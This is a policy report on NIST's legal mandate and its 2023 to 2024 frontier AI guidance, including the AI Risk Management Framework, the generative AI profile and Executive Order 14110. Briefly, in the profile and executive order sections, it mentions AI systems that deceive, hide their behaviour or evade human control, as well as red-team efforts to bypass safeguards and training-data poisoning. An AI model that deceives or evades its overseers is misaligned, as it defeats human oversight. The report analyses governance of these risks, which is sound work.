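# NIST as a writer of frontier AI safety standards, 2023 to 2024: its mandate and its capacity

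## What is NIST, and what may it do?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's measurement standards, studies how to test materials, machines and software, and publishes technical guidance for companies and public bodies. Its statutory mandate on artificial intelligence dates from January 2021. In 2023 and 2024 the White House also gave it much of the job of working out how to test and manage frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that were among the most capable at the time. Part of that job concerned red-teaming, a structured form of testing in which people look for a system's flaws by trying to make it fail or do harm.

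NIST publishes voluntary guidance and does not regulate AI companies. A company may ignore the guidance without penalty unless some other law, rule or contract requires compliance. A legislature, a regulator or a government buyer can impose such a requirement, and state legislatures have begun to point AI developers toward NIST's framework in this way, as Fryc describes in *Incentives or Obligations?*. Whether NIST's documents can end up governing AI companies therefore depends less on NIST's own power over them than on what Congress lets it write and whether the documents are precise enough for others to enforce.

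### From weights and measures to software

Congress created NIST on 3 March 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. By NIST's own account, American measurement then lagged behind that of the United Kingdom and Germany, which made American industry less competitive. In August 1988 Congress rewrote the bureau's list of functions and gave it its present name. IEEE's *NIST*, a reference entry, attributes the new name to a wider mandate, under which the agency would help develop technology and pass it to industry as well as calibrate instruments.

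NIST had six laboratories in March 2025, when it last updated NIST's *Laboratories*, its guide to them. The Physical Measurement Laboratory sets the definitive US standards for nearly every kind of measurement in commerce and research, and calibrates instruments against them. The Material Measurement Laboratory issues certified reference materials, which a chemist can use to check that her own equipment reads true. Others work on manufacturing and construction, on communications, and on research with neutrons. The Information Technology Laboratory deals with computing: it produces standards, measurements and tests for the security, usability and reliability of information systems. (Congress received notice of a reorganisation in April 2026, according to NIST's budget request for fiscal year 2027, so the count may have changed.)

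Most of this work aims at results that others can repeat. For example, two shops' scales agree because their calibrations trace back to the same reference. In 2023 nobody had a comparable reference for measuring how much a language model helps someone trying to poison people, and it was unclear how far NIST's methods would carry over.

### Advice, standards and regulations

People use the vocabulary of standards loosely, and the official definition is too broad to help much. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instruction to federal agencies on how to use standards, defines a "standard" as any rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, if they are for common and repeated use. It also includes definitions of terms, test methods, sampling procedures and labelling. Nearly everything NIST publishes on AI could qualify.

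This report uses narrower senses of these terms. A guideline is advice on how to do something. An enforceable standard is a text precise enough for an assessor to determine whether a developer meets it. A regulation is a requirement with the force of law. OMB borrows a definition of "technical regulation" from the World Trade Organization, a document on product characteristics or production methods "with which compliance is mandatory". The same text can therefore be a standard in one country and a regulation in another where the law makes it compulsory.

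Conformity assessment means showing that a product or an organisation meets the requirements. OMB includes testing, inspection, certification, audits of management systems, and the accreditation of those who carry them out. It also includes a supplier's own declaration, and expresses no preference between that and a certificate from an outside body. The choice matters for AI because a rule that accepts a developer's word is much weaker than one that requires assessment by an independent laboratory.

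Advice can be far from an enforceable standard. Suppose developers are advised to test their models for misuse before release. A company could follow that advice by spending an afternoon typing hostile questions or by hiring forty biologists for six months.

Now suppose a standard specifies Misuse Test A, version 2, a fixed set of 200 requests for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer puts each request to the model five times with the public product's safeguards switched on. The model passes if expert graders find usable help in no more than 4 of the 1,000 answers. The developer must keep every request, answer and grade for five years, along with the model's version number. An assessor who arrives a year later can count the answers graded as usable and say whether the company complied, whereas under the first text she could say only that it had done something.

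Precision of this kind makes a standard checkable, but not necessarily good. A model might pass Misuse Test A and still help with a request that isn't among the test's 200, or the graders might disagree so much that the score means little. Somebody has to establish that the test measures what it is meant to measure, and that part of the work is closest to what NIST already does.

### What the general statute permits

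Congress lists 13 functions for NIST in section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, followed by 32 activities NIST may carry out to perform them. The verbs in these lists largely determine what NIST may do. Formally, the powers belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director.

"Develop" is the strongest of these verbs. NIST may develop the national standards of measurement, methods for testing equipment and systems, and standard interfaces for computers. It may also "perform research to develop standards and test methods" for the effective use of computers. On a plain reading, NIST may already write something like Misuse Test A, with the requests, the grading rules and even a proposed pass mark, but the power to develop a test doesn't require anyone to use it.

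Several other verbs describe NIST as a helper. It may "assist" industry, "advise" industry and government, and "cooperate" with agencies, states, foreign governments and private organisations in establishing codes, specifications and voluntary standards. NIST's scientists can sit on a standards committee, draft for it and supply measurements, but they cannot dictate what it adopts. Congress chose similar wording for cybersecurity in 2014, when it had NIST "facilitate and support" a set of standards that the statute describes as voluntary, consensus-based and "industry-led".

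NIST coordinates the standards work of federal, state and local governments with that of the private sector, to cut duplication. It can convene the parties and point out when two of them are writing the same standard, but it cannot order another federal department to stop. The guide *U.S. Standards System* explains that NIST has no control or oversight over other federal agencies in this work.

NIST may "certify" measuring apparatus and reference materials. On its face, that power does not extend to certifying that an AI model is safe. The list of permitted activities ends with a clause allowing others "similar to those specified". A lawyer might argue that this clause covers a certificate for an AI testing tool, but it is hard to see how it could cover a licence to release a model.

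Congress also set limits on what NIST may do in cybersecurity. When NIST supports standards to protect critical infrastructure, its director may not require specific solutions or products, or require that products "be designed, developed, or manufactured in a particular manner". No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that companies share with NIST for this purpose to regulate anybody, so companies can speak openly to NIST. Existing duties to report to regulators stay in place. These prohibitions cover only the infrastructure work, but the AI mandate has a shorter version.

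NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency", and the statute supports that description. A company does not need NIST's permission to train or release a model. None of the functions and activities listed in the statute gives NIST the power to impose fines or a general power to demand a company's records or access to its systems. A developer can therefore decline to hand over a model for testing.

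NIST writes cybersecurity standards and guidelines for federal agencies under statutes and executive orders. IEEE's *Nist Standards* notes that some of these are mandatory. Their legal force comes from the statutes and applies primarily to government offices. Most other users of NIST's standards adopt them by choice.

### The preference for private standards

NIST is part of a federal government that prefers outside standards to its own. Congress wrote this preference into law in section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this requirement if compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain the reasons to OMB.

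OMB's Circular A-119 describes such a body as an association or technical society whose process is open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. It gives due process, including adequate notice and time to review drafts, and it hears appeals. It decides by consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but "not necessarily unanimity". OMB distinguishes the standards these bodies produce from a "government-unique standard", which the federal government develops for its own use.

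The rule governs which standards agencies *use* and does not forbid them to write their own. OMB reads "impractical" broadly, to include cases where a consensus standard would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another. If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets an agency develop its own, borrow one from elsewhere, ask a private body to write one, or run an open process itself on the same principles. Because the testing of frontier models was so new, these options would probably have mattered more than the general preference for consensus standards.

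However, if a private body is likely to publish a practical standard in good time, OMB tells agencies not to develop their own and to join or at least monitor the private effort. A NIST team working on frontier models would therefore have had to keep checking whether a private body was about to publish a standard. Any private committee on the subject would have needed AI developers to take part, since they employ many of the people who understand the models. The requirement of balance is meant to prevent developers from controlling such a committee.

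OMB also says in the circular that the preference for private standards does not restrict an agency's authority to set "the level of acceptable risk" where a statute has given it that authority. Standards are to help with such things as test methods, sampling procedures and protocols. In the invented test, choosing the 200 requests and training the graders is technical work, but setting the pass mark so that 4 usable answers in 1,000 are tolerable and 5 are not is a decision about how much danger the public should bear. NIST could suggest a number but had no statutory authority to impose one, and in 2023 Congress had not given any other agency the general job of doing so for frontier models.

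OMB also asks agencies to prefer performance standards, which state the required result, over prescriptive standards, which specify how to achieve it. Misuse Test A would fit this preference because it counts harmful answers and lets the developer choose how to prevent them. A rule requiring every developer to install a particular filter would be prescriptive.

### The AI mandate of 2020

Congress gave NIST a specific role in AI through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as Division E of that year's defence authorisation act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's part of the Initiative Act is section 278h-1 in the same title of the U.S. Code.

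The section begins with what NIST "shall" do, which is to "advance" frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI and "support the development" of a risk framework and of technical standards, including standards for detecting bias. NIST could fulfil these duties without finishing a single standard of its own. The section then gives a long list of things the director "may" do, including supporting research and voluntary standards on safety, on resistance to adversarial attack, and on "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks". This optional list covers all the components of an enforceable standard.

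Congress also ordered three documents from NIST. Two were narrow and due within a year. They were guidance on voluntary data sharing and best practices for the datasets used to train AI systems. The broadest was a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress used softer wording for this one, writing that the director "shall work to develop" it with public and private organisations within two years of 1 January 2021. The framework had to offer standards and practices for building AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, and to set common definitions for words such as "explainability" and "robustness". NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023) describes the framework as voluntary, "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic".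 Because it was written for organisations of every size and sector, it was unlikely to set a threshold that a few very large models had to meet.

Congress limited the framework less strictly than it did in cybersecurity. The framework must not require the use of specific information or communications products or services. But the AI section omits the cybersecurity bans on requiring particular solutions or a particular manner of design, and the rule that keeps companies' information away from regulators. So nothing in the AI section would have stopped NIST from publishing a named test with a numerical threshold, as long as developers were free to ignore it.

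Two further provisions matter for frontier models. The first is that NIST "shall participate" in developing AI standards and specifications, so that they are fit for purpose and come out of consensus processes open to all. It does not give NIST's vote more weight than others'. The second, which Congress added in August 2022, allows NIST to set up testbeds, including virtual ones, to examine what may lead to "failure in, malfunction of, or attacks on" AI systems. This is the closest the section comes to red-teaming, but NIST still needs a company's consent to test its unreleased model.

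### Why the proposals of 2023 led to NIST

Many of the regulatory ideas of 2023, including licensing, assumed a written standard that did not yet exist. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* summarises a Senate bill that provides for certification, but whoever certifies a system, whether the developer or an outside body, needs a standard to certify against. NIST was the obvious candidate to write one because it already had a mandate on AI, a published framework and long experience of convening industry.

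Other lawmakers wanted to apply the existing framework immediately. Two bills that the R Street Institute (2024) describes would have had OMB direct federal agencies to adopt it in their own use of AI. In 2026, Representative Ted Lieu was still asking Congress to impose that duty in *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), which suggests that even federal agencies had no statutory obligation to follow it.

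## What do the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile ask of developers?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Lieu wanted federal agencies to use, is 42 pages long. It describes what an organisation should have in place to manage the risks of its AI systems, and leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is too much. In July 2024 NIST added a longer companion for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. This generative AI profile suggests more than 200 actions but, like the framework, sets no limit that a model has to stay under. NIST labels 31 of the actions as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the subject in either document closest to the worst risks of frontier models.

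### How NIST wrote the framework

NIST began developing the framework in July 2021 with a request for information. It then published a concept paper and released two full drafts for comment, in March and August 2022. It also held three workshops. More than 240 contributors had taken part by the time NIST released the framework in January 2023.

NIST chose the framework's loose design at the outset, so the many contributors did not water down a stricter text. The AI Risk Management Framework reprints in an appendix the attributes that NIST set for it when the work began, and states that they "have remained intact". The framework was to be voluntary, "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that an organisation could use it under any country's rules. Those aims left little room for fixed requirements, whatever the commenters wanted.

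### Characteristics, functions and subcategories

The first half of the AI RMF sets out seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability (the system does its intended job, and keeps doing it)
- safety
- security and resilience (it withstands attacks and recovers from them)
- accountability and transparency (people who deal with it can get information about it)
- explainability and interpretability (they can learn how it works and what its output means)
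- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias

In the AI Risk Management Framework, Tabassi treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't do its intended job can hardly be trustworthy in other ways. Her definition of safety comes from an international technical specification. It says a system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment, so much depends on who defines those conditions.

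The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For instance, adding privacy protections to a model with little training data may make it less accurate. Under the framework, organisations should settle these trade-offs in context and explain their reasons openly. Measurement can reveal a trade-off, according to the framework, but the choice still depends on the values at stake.

The second half, called the Core, has four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, lines of responsibility and dealings with suppliers. Map means working out what a particular system is for, who might use it and whom it could harm. Measure means testing the system and tracking the risks that have been mapped. Manage means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead with the system.

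The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory usually describes an outcome in a sentence or two. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under Measure 2.1, the organisation has documented its test sets, its metrics and the details of its testing tools. NIST's online Playbook, which is also voluntary, suggests ways to achieve these outcomes. Tabassi warns that the actions in the Core are not "a checklist", and allows organisations to apply all the subcategories or choose among them.

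### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application and changes as norms change. Under the framework, an organisation should follow any existing legal, industry or professional criteria. If there are none, it "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for itself.

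Existing rules might largely settle how much risk a bank or a hospital can tolerate. A frontier developer in 2023 had few such rules, so in practice it would set its own risk tolerance and measure itself against it. It would also choose its own metrics, since the AI Risk Management Framework leaves both the metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment.

Under one much stricter passage, development and deployment of a system that presents unacceptable risk "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage that risk sufficiently. The framework's examples of unacceptable risk include cases where "catastrophic risks are present". Read alone, this would stop a developer whose model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. But the framework gives no method for establishing whether a catastrophic risk is present and gives nobody outside the company a role in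 the decision, so a developer that trusts its own safeguards can conclude that the passage doesn't require it to stop.

Tabassi acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance, as was plausibly the case for frontier models.

### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. The AI RMF prescribes no template, so a profile can be as detailed as its writers wish. NIST wrote the generative AI profile because Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required it. NIST published the profile in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*.

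The profile begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST suggests, in a footnote, one way to sort them:

- **Malfunctions of the model or its parts.** These are confabulation (confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations), dangerous, violent or hateful content, harmful bias or homogenisation, and faults that enter through other companies' data and components.
- **Misuse by people.** NIST places CBRN here, along with information security (hacking), information integrity (disinformation), and obscene, degrading or abusive content. It also includes "human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it.
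- **Effects on society.** These are environmental impacts and threats to intellectual property.

The twelfth risk, data privacy, appears under all three headings.

Most of the document is tables of suggested actions. Each table starts with a subcategory copied from the AI RMF, and every action below it has a code. GV-1.3-003, for example, is the third action under Govern 1.3. A second column shows which of the twelve risks the action addresses, and a line at the foot of the table lists the kinds of work involved, such as AI development or procurement. A company that already organises its work by the AI RMF can therefore find the additions for generative AI quickly.

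A count of the two texts gives these totals:

| Function | Categories in the AI RMF | Subcategories in the AI RMF | Subcategories with actions in the profile | Actions in the profile | Actions labelled CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | 15 | 58 | 13 |
| Map | 5 | 18 | 9 | 39 | 4 |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | 16 | 72 | 9 |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | 9 | 43 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 72 | 49 | 212 | 31 |

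The profile has no actions for 23 of the subcategories. These include Map 1.5, under which an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances, and Manage 1.1, under which it decides whether development or deployment should proceed. A frontier developer looking for help with these two decisions would have to assemble that help from actions elsewhere in the tables.

NIST says the gaps exist because the profile drew on a public working group that concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure, and that it may add the missing subcategories later. The group's interests also affected the balance of the actions. Around 70 are labeled for information integrity, more than twice as many as for CBRN, and many of the information integrity actions concern watermarks and other ways of tracing where content came from.

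### What changed between April and July 2024

NIST took comments on April's initial public draft of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) until 2 June, and asked whether it should combine or condense some of the actions. The tables of actions shrank from 52 pages in the draft to 35 in the final text, and their heading changed from "Actions to Manage GAI Risks" to "Suggested Actions to Manage GAI Risks" (GAI being generative AI).

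NIST kept twelve risks but changed what some of them cover. It moved hateful content from a category on toxicity and bias to one on dangerous and violent content. It widened "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities".

Other changes moved the profile away from frontier concerns. In April, NIST said that "generative AI" in the document generally meant generative dual-use foundation models, the executive order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. In July, it wrote "generative foundation models" instead, which also includes less dangerous models.

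The draft had also defined human-AI configuration to include "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", meaning that a system might pursue something its developers did not intend, or hide what it was doing. NIST dropped both phrases from the final definition, which mainly covers the ways people misjudge AI systems or grow attached to them. NIST also added a sentence that limits the profile to risks with an existing base of evidence and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems".

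The profile's limit would leave a standard for frontier models behind the models it was meant to cover, because each new frontier model is more capable than those already studied. There is still a reasonable argument for the limit, since a measurement agency has little to offer on a hazard that nobody has observed, and companies may ignore guidance that strays too far from their experience.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

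By NIST's definition, the CBRN risk is that generative AI makes it easier to find or piece together harmful information, or the ability to design something harmful. This covers CBRN weapons and other dangerous substances. It discusses the risk in less than a page and distinguishes the language models behind chatbots from specialised scientific tools.

Much of the relevant biological and chemical knowledge is already public. The worry is that language models could help people analyse and combine it, especially those without scientific training. NIST cites research in which the models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" in planning a biological attack. It concludes that the best models at the time of those studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of such an attack.

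NIST also points out that making and using a chemical or biological agent still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. A chatbot that supplies information could therefore be dangerous if information is mainly what malicious people lack, but it may add little to the risk if they mainly lack laboratory skill or ingredients, unless it can help with those too.

The specialised tools are AI systems trained on scientific data to help with chemical and biological design. NIST thinks they may go beyond what text-based models can do, and could contribute to the design of new harmful agents. It says existing tools lack some of the capabilities it discusses, and that monitoring the tools and their access to relevant data would improve continuing assessments of the risk.

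In its April draft, NIST reported that red-teamers had got GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to give general information on unconventional weapons, including potentially vulnerable targets and companies that could help to build a weapon. NIST also wrote that the ability of AI to assist with weapons planning "should be carefully monitored". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) addressed the CBRN category in a response submitted on the last day for comments. The final July text dropped the GPT-4 example and that "should", but it is broader in one respect, because it counts design capabilities as well as information as part of the risk.

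Together, the 31 CBRN actions amount to an outline of a frontier safety policy. Before developing a highly capable model, a company should establish a test plan and a response policy covering CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities (GV-1.3-003). It should set "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when deciding whether to deploy (GV-1.3-002). Policies should provide for independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and national security professionals should take part where a system may threaten national security. Employees who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety should be protected. Other actions cover dangerous material in training data and monitoring after release.

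The company should also "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). This is weaker than the AI RMF's recommendation to stop, but more practical, since a company that has never worked out who can order a halt may find it hard to carry one out.

None of the 31 actions specifies which questions to put to the model, how skilled the testers must be, or how much help from the model would be too much. Each company decides these for itself, so two companies could adopt every action, test for quite different things, and reach opposite decisions about models of similar ability.

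### Could an inspector fail a developer?

Measure 2.6 is a fair test case because it deals directly with safety. In Tabassi's wording, the organisation regularly evaluates its system for safety risks, and the system is "demonstrated to be safe", can fail safely, and has remaining risk that "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The metrics should reflect factors such as robustness, real-time monitoring and how fast the organisation responds to failures.

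The profile attaches seven actions to this subcategory. The first concerns the welfare of people who see violent or sexual material while working on the model. Others concern harmful content in training data, fine-tuned versions of a model, errors in generated code, and recovery from security problems. The last two come closest to frontier risk. Under MS-2.6-006, the developer should verify that its systems "properly handle queries" that could lead to malicious uses, including cyberattacks and "weapons creation". Under MS-2.6-007, it should "regularly evaluate" how vulnerable the system is to people bypassing its safety measures.

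Suppose a legislature has made Measure 2.6 and its seven actions compulsory, and an inspector asks a frontier developer for evidence on weapons queries. The developer shows her a log of 30 hostile questions, all of which the model refused. She may think 30 is far too few, but she has no required minimum to cite. She also can't say whether "properly" requires a refusal or allows an answer at the level of a school textbook. She then learns that the last attempt to defeat the safeguards was eleven months and two model updates ago. Whether that counts as "regularly" is also a matter of opinion.

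The wording on tolerance in Measure 2.6 is a bigger problem, because each developer sets its own limit. Two developers might put the same 1,000 hostile requests to their models. The first tolerates up to 50 usable answers and its model gives 40, while the second tolerates up to 4 and its model gives 6. If these counts stand for the remaining risk, the first developer satisfies the measure and the second does not, even though the second developer's model is much safer. A law that enforced this wording unchanged would reward developers for setting loose limits.

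An inspector applying the framework could fail a developer that had no record of any safety evaluation, or that had released a model exceeding its own written risk tolerance. She might also fail one that had never written down a tolerance, since Map 1.5 calls for it. These checks would catch a negligent company, and a company that expects an inspection may take more care over what it writes. But they would not establish that a model was safe by any measure other than the company's own.

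A developer could also reply that an action does not apply to it, because NIST says that not every action is relevant to every organisation and leaves applicability to "organizational considerations". A statute could remove that defence. It could also supply the missing limit, since the AI RMF already tells organisations to follow tolerances set by law. If the statute named a test and allowed 4 usable answers in 1,000, the inspector could apply Measure 2.6 as worded, but she would be relying almost entirely on the statute and the test.

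Compliance specialists have already tried to make the profile checkable. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security and risk controls, includes a table matching the profile's actions to its own controls. The table places GV-1.3-003, the test plan for CBRN and cyber capabilities, within one existing control. It gives no applicable control for GV-1.3-001, a long list of factors to "consider" when setting risk tiers. The difference is understandable, because an auditor can ask to see a test plan but will find it hard to verify that somebody considered a factor.

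### The argument over flexible guidance

NIST had good reasons to avoid fixed thresholds in a framework meant for every sector. No single number would suit both a company screening job applicants and one running a chatbot, and small organisations can use only the parts they have the resources for. Chloe Autio, who helped write the generative AI profile, made a similar case for it. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*, she said it was designed to be voluntary, adaptable and flexible. Some users might only want to learn about risks they had overlooked, and others could work through the detailed actions.

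A weightier reason is that methods of measuring AI risk are immature. In 2023 Tabassi wrote that there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure it. She warned that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. Eighteen months later NIST still thought that the available methods of testing generative AI before deployment might be inadequate or badly matched to the conditions of use. For example, passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model can do the job. A threshold based on such tests could give false assurance, and developers might tune their models to pass.

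The profile is consistent with this explanation. For bias, where researchers had spent years developing measures, NIST names statistical measures of fairness and particular benchmarks, such as a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For CBRN it names no benchmark, though it suggests Dioptra as a testing environment for several risks, including CBRN. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* describes Dioptra as a platform that helps developers measure how certain attacks degrade a system's performance, which is different from measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

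The objection to this flexibility is that the developer sets the limit, chooses the test and judges the result. Competition gives it a motive to be lenient at each step. Tabassi acknowledges part of the problem, writing that using the AI RMF will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives" for effective risk management. Independent assessors could help, but Measure 1.3 accepts internal experts instead, provided they were not front-line developers of the system.

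The case for flexibility seems convincing for the framework as a whole, but it is weaker for frontier models. Few companies build them, so guidance for those companies need not also suit a small business or a hiring department. The AI RMF leaves the form of profiles open, so NIST could have written a separate, much more specific profile for frontier models.

Immature measurement is also a better reason to avoid pass marks than to avoid common tests. NIST could have specified a test procedure and a reporting format without setting a pass mark. If every frontier developer gave its models the same prompts under the same conditions and graded the answers by the same rules, outsiders could at least compare the results. A pass mark could follow once people understood what the scores meant. The practical obstacles would have included the danger of publishing detailed questions about weapons and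 the likelihood that the test would soon become too easy for newer models. NIST might have kept the questions confidential and replaced them regularly, though that would have required continuing work by people with scarce expertise.

### Uptake and revision

The AI RMF has spread beyond NIST. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a copy of the agency's web page from that January, lists Japanese and Arabic translations and a profile on AI and human rights from the US Department of State, written as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society. A separate NIST page gives examples of organisations that use the framework or build on it. Some state laws also name NIST's documents.

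Translations and citations show the framework's reach, but not whether it has changed what developers do. A company can cite the AI RMF in a policy document without changing any of its release decisions. Tabassi wrote in 2023 that NIST would work with the AI community to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including whether AI systems had become measurably more trustworthy.

NIST always intended to revise the framework, and planned a review with formal public input by 2028 at the latest. By June 2026 it was already revising it, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, which read "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised". The page still listed the July 2024 text as the generative AI profile. According to the page, NIST also released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would point operators toward specific risk management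 practices.

In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* still described the revised version as "in progress". It links the revision to the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The most obvious candidate for removal in the framework is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Misinformation features far more in the generative AI profile than in the framework, although the instruction as NIST reports it names only the framework. NIST could make all three deletions without changing Measure 2.6, which relies on the developer's own risk tolerance.

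## What did Executive Order 14110 tell NIST to do, and could any of it bind companies?

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It instructed NIST to write the generative AI profile. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so, usually from a statute. For one part of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to have the Department of Commerce require reports from developers of very powerful models, including the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Developers only had to report these results, so they could comply even if the results were terrible. Everything else NIST wrote for frontier developers under the order was voluntary.

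### Five tasks in 270 days

By Neil Chilson's count, the order called for 136 deliverables across the government. His *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it the third-longest executive order in American history. Chilson, a critic of the order, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

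Section 4.1(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out NIST's main tasks, which were due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. The table matches each task to the product that fits it best.

| Task in section 4.1(a) | Due | Product | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 26 July 2024 | Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Draft 29 April 2024, final 26 July 2024 |
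| A companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 | NIST SP 800-218A | Draft 29 April 2024, final 26 July 2024 |
| An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | 26 July 2024 | A series of challenges on telling AI-made content from human work | Launched in spring 2024 |
| Guidelines for red-teaming, including guidelines on managing the safety of dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 | NIST AI 800-1 | First draft only, 26 July 2024 |
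| Testing environments, developed with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation | 26 July 2024 | Dioptra, free testing software | 26 July 2024 |

NIST finished both companions on the last permitted day, a rollout Tech Policy Press called "down-to-the-wire". The AI RMF had taken NIST about eighteen months, twice as long as Biden allowed for all five tasks. The software companion deals largely with threats to training data. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the companion recommends that developers analyse their data for tampering and for "poisoning", in which an attacker plants bad examples to corrupt what a model learns.

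NIST made less progress on the two tasks closest to a frontier standard, red-teaming guidance and benchmarks. It had only a draft of voluntary red-teaming practices, open for comment until 9 September. Biden had asked it to focus its benchmarks on capabilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The challenges NIST launched in the spring did not cover those capabilities, and none of the five products it announced in July was a benchmark for either field.

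NIST could still claim to have met the benchmark deadline, because Biden had asked it only to launch an initiative by then. Much of section 4.1(a) is worded this loosely. It told NIST to "help" ensure that testing environments were available and to write guidelines promoting "consensus industry standards", which suggests that private bodies would write the standards. Biden also told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether models could generate nuclear, biological and chemical threats, so a real test like the invented Misuse Test A might have come from Energy instead of NIST.

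The order also gave NIST smaller jobs. NIST was to work with industry on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, including ways to check that suppliers screened properly. Its other tasks were to work on labelling and detecting AI-made content, evaluating a privacy technique, and a plan for engaging with other countries on AI standards. It published a final report on synthetic content on 20 November 2024, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

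The order also included a plan to make parts of the AI RMF compulsory for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the framework into safety guidelines for these operators. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps by the relevant agencies to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". The plan relied on regulators that already had authority over those industries, and it targeted users of AI more than frontier developers. Even if Homeland Security met its deadline, the 240 days would have ended in late December 2024, four weeks before the order ended.

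### Which developers had to report

The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model by five features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without people labelling each example.
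- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching these abilities. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens could be a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model contains the relevant knowledge.

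The last feature is hard to apply in advance, because a developer can usually learn what a model can do only by testing it, and a company could avoid finding out. The order therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power, which applied until Commerce defined its own. A developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

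Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum throughout. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the peak rate of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. About 50,000 H100s running at that rate would reach the cluster threshold.

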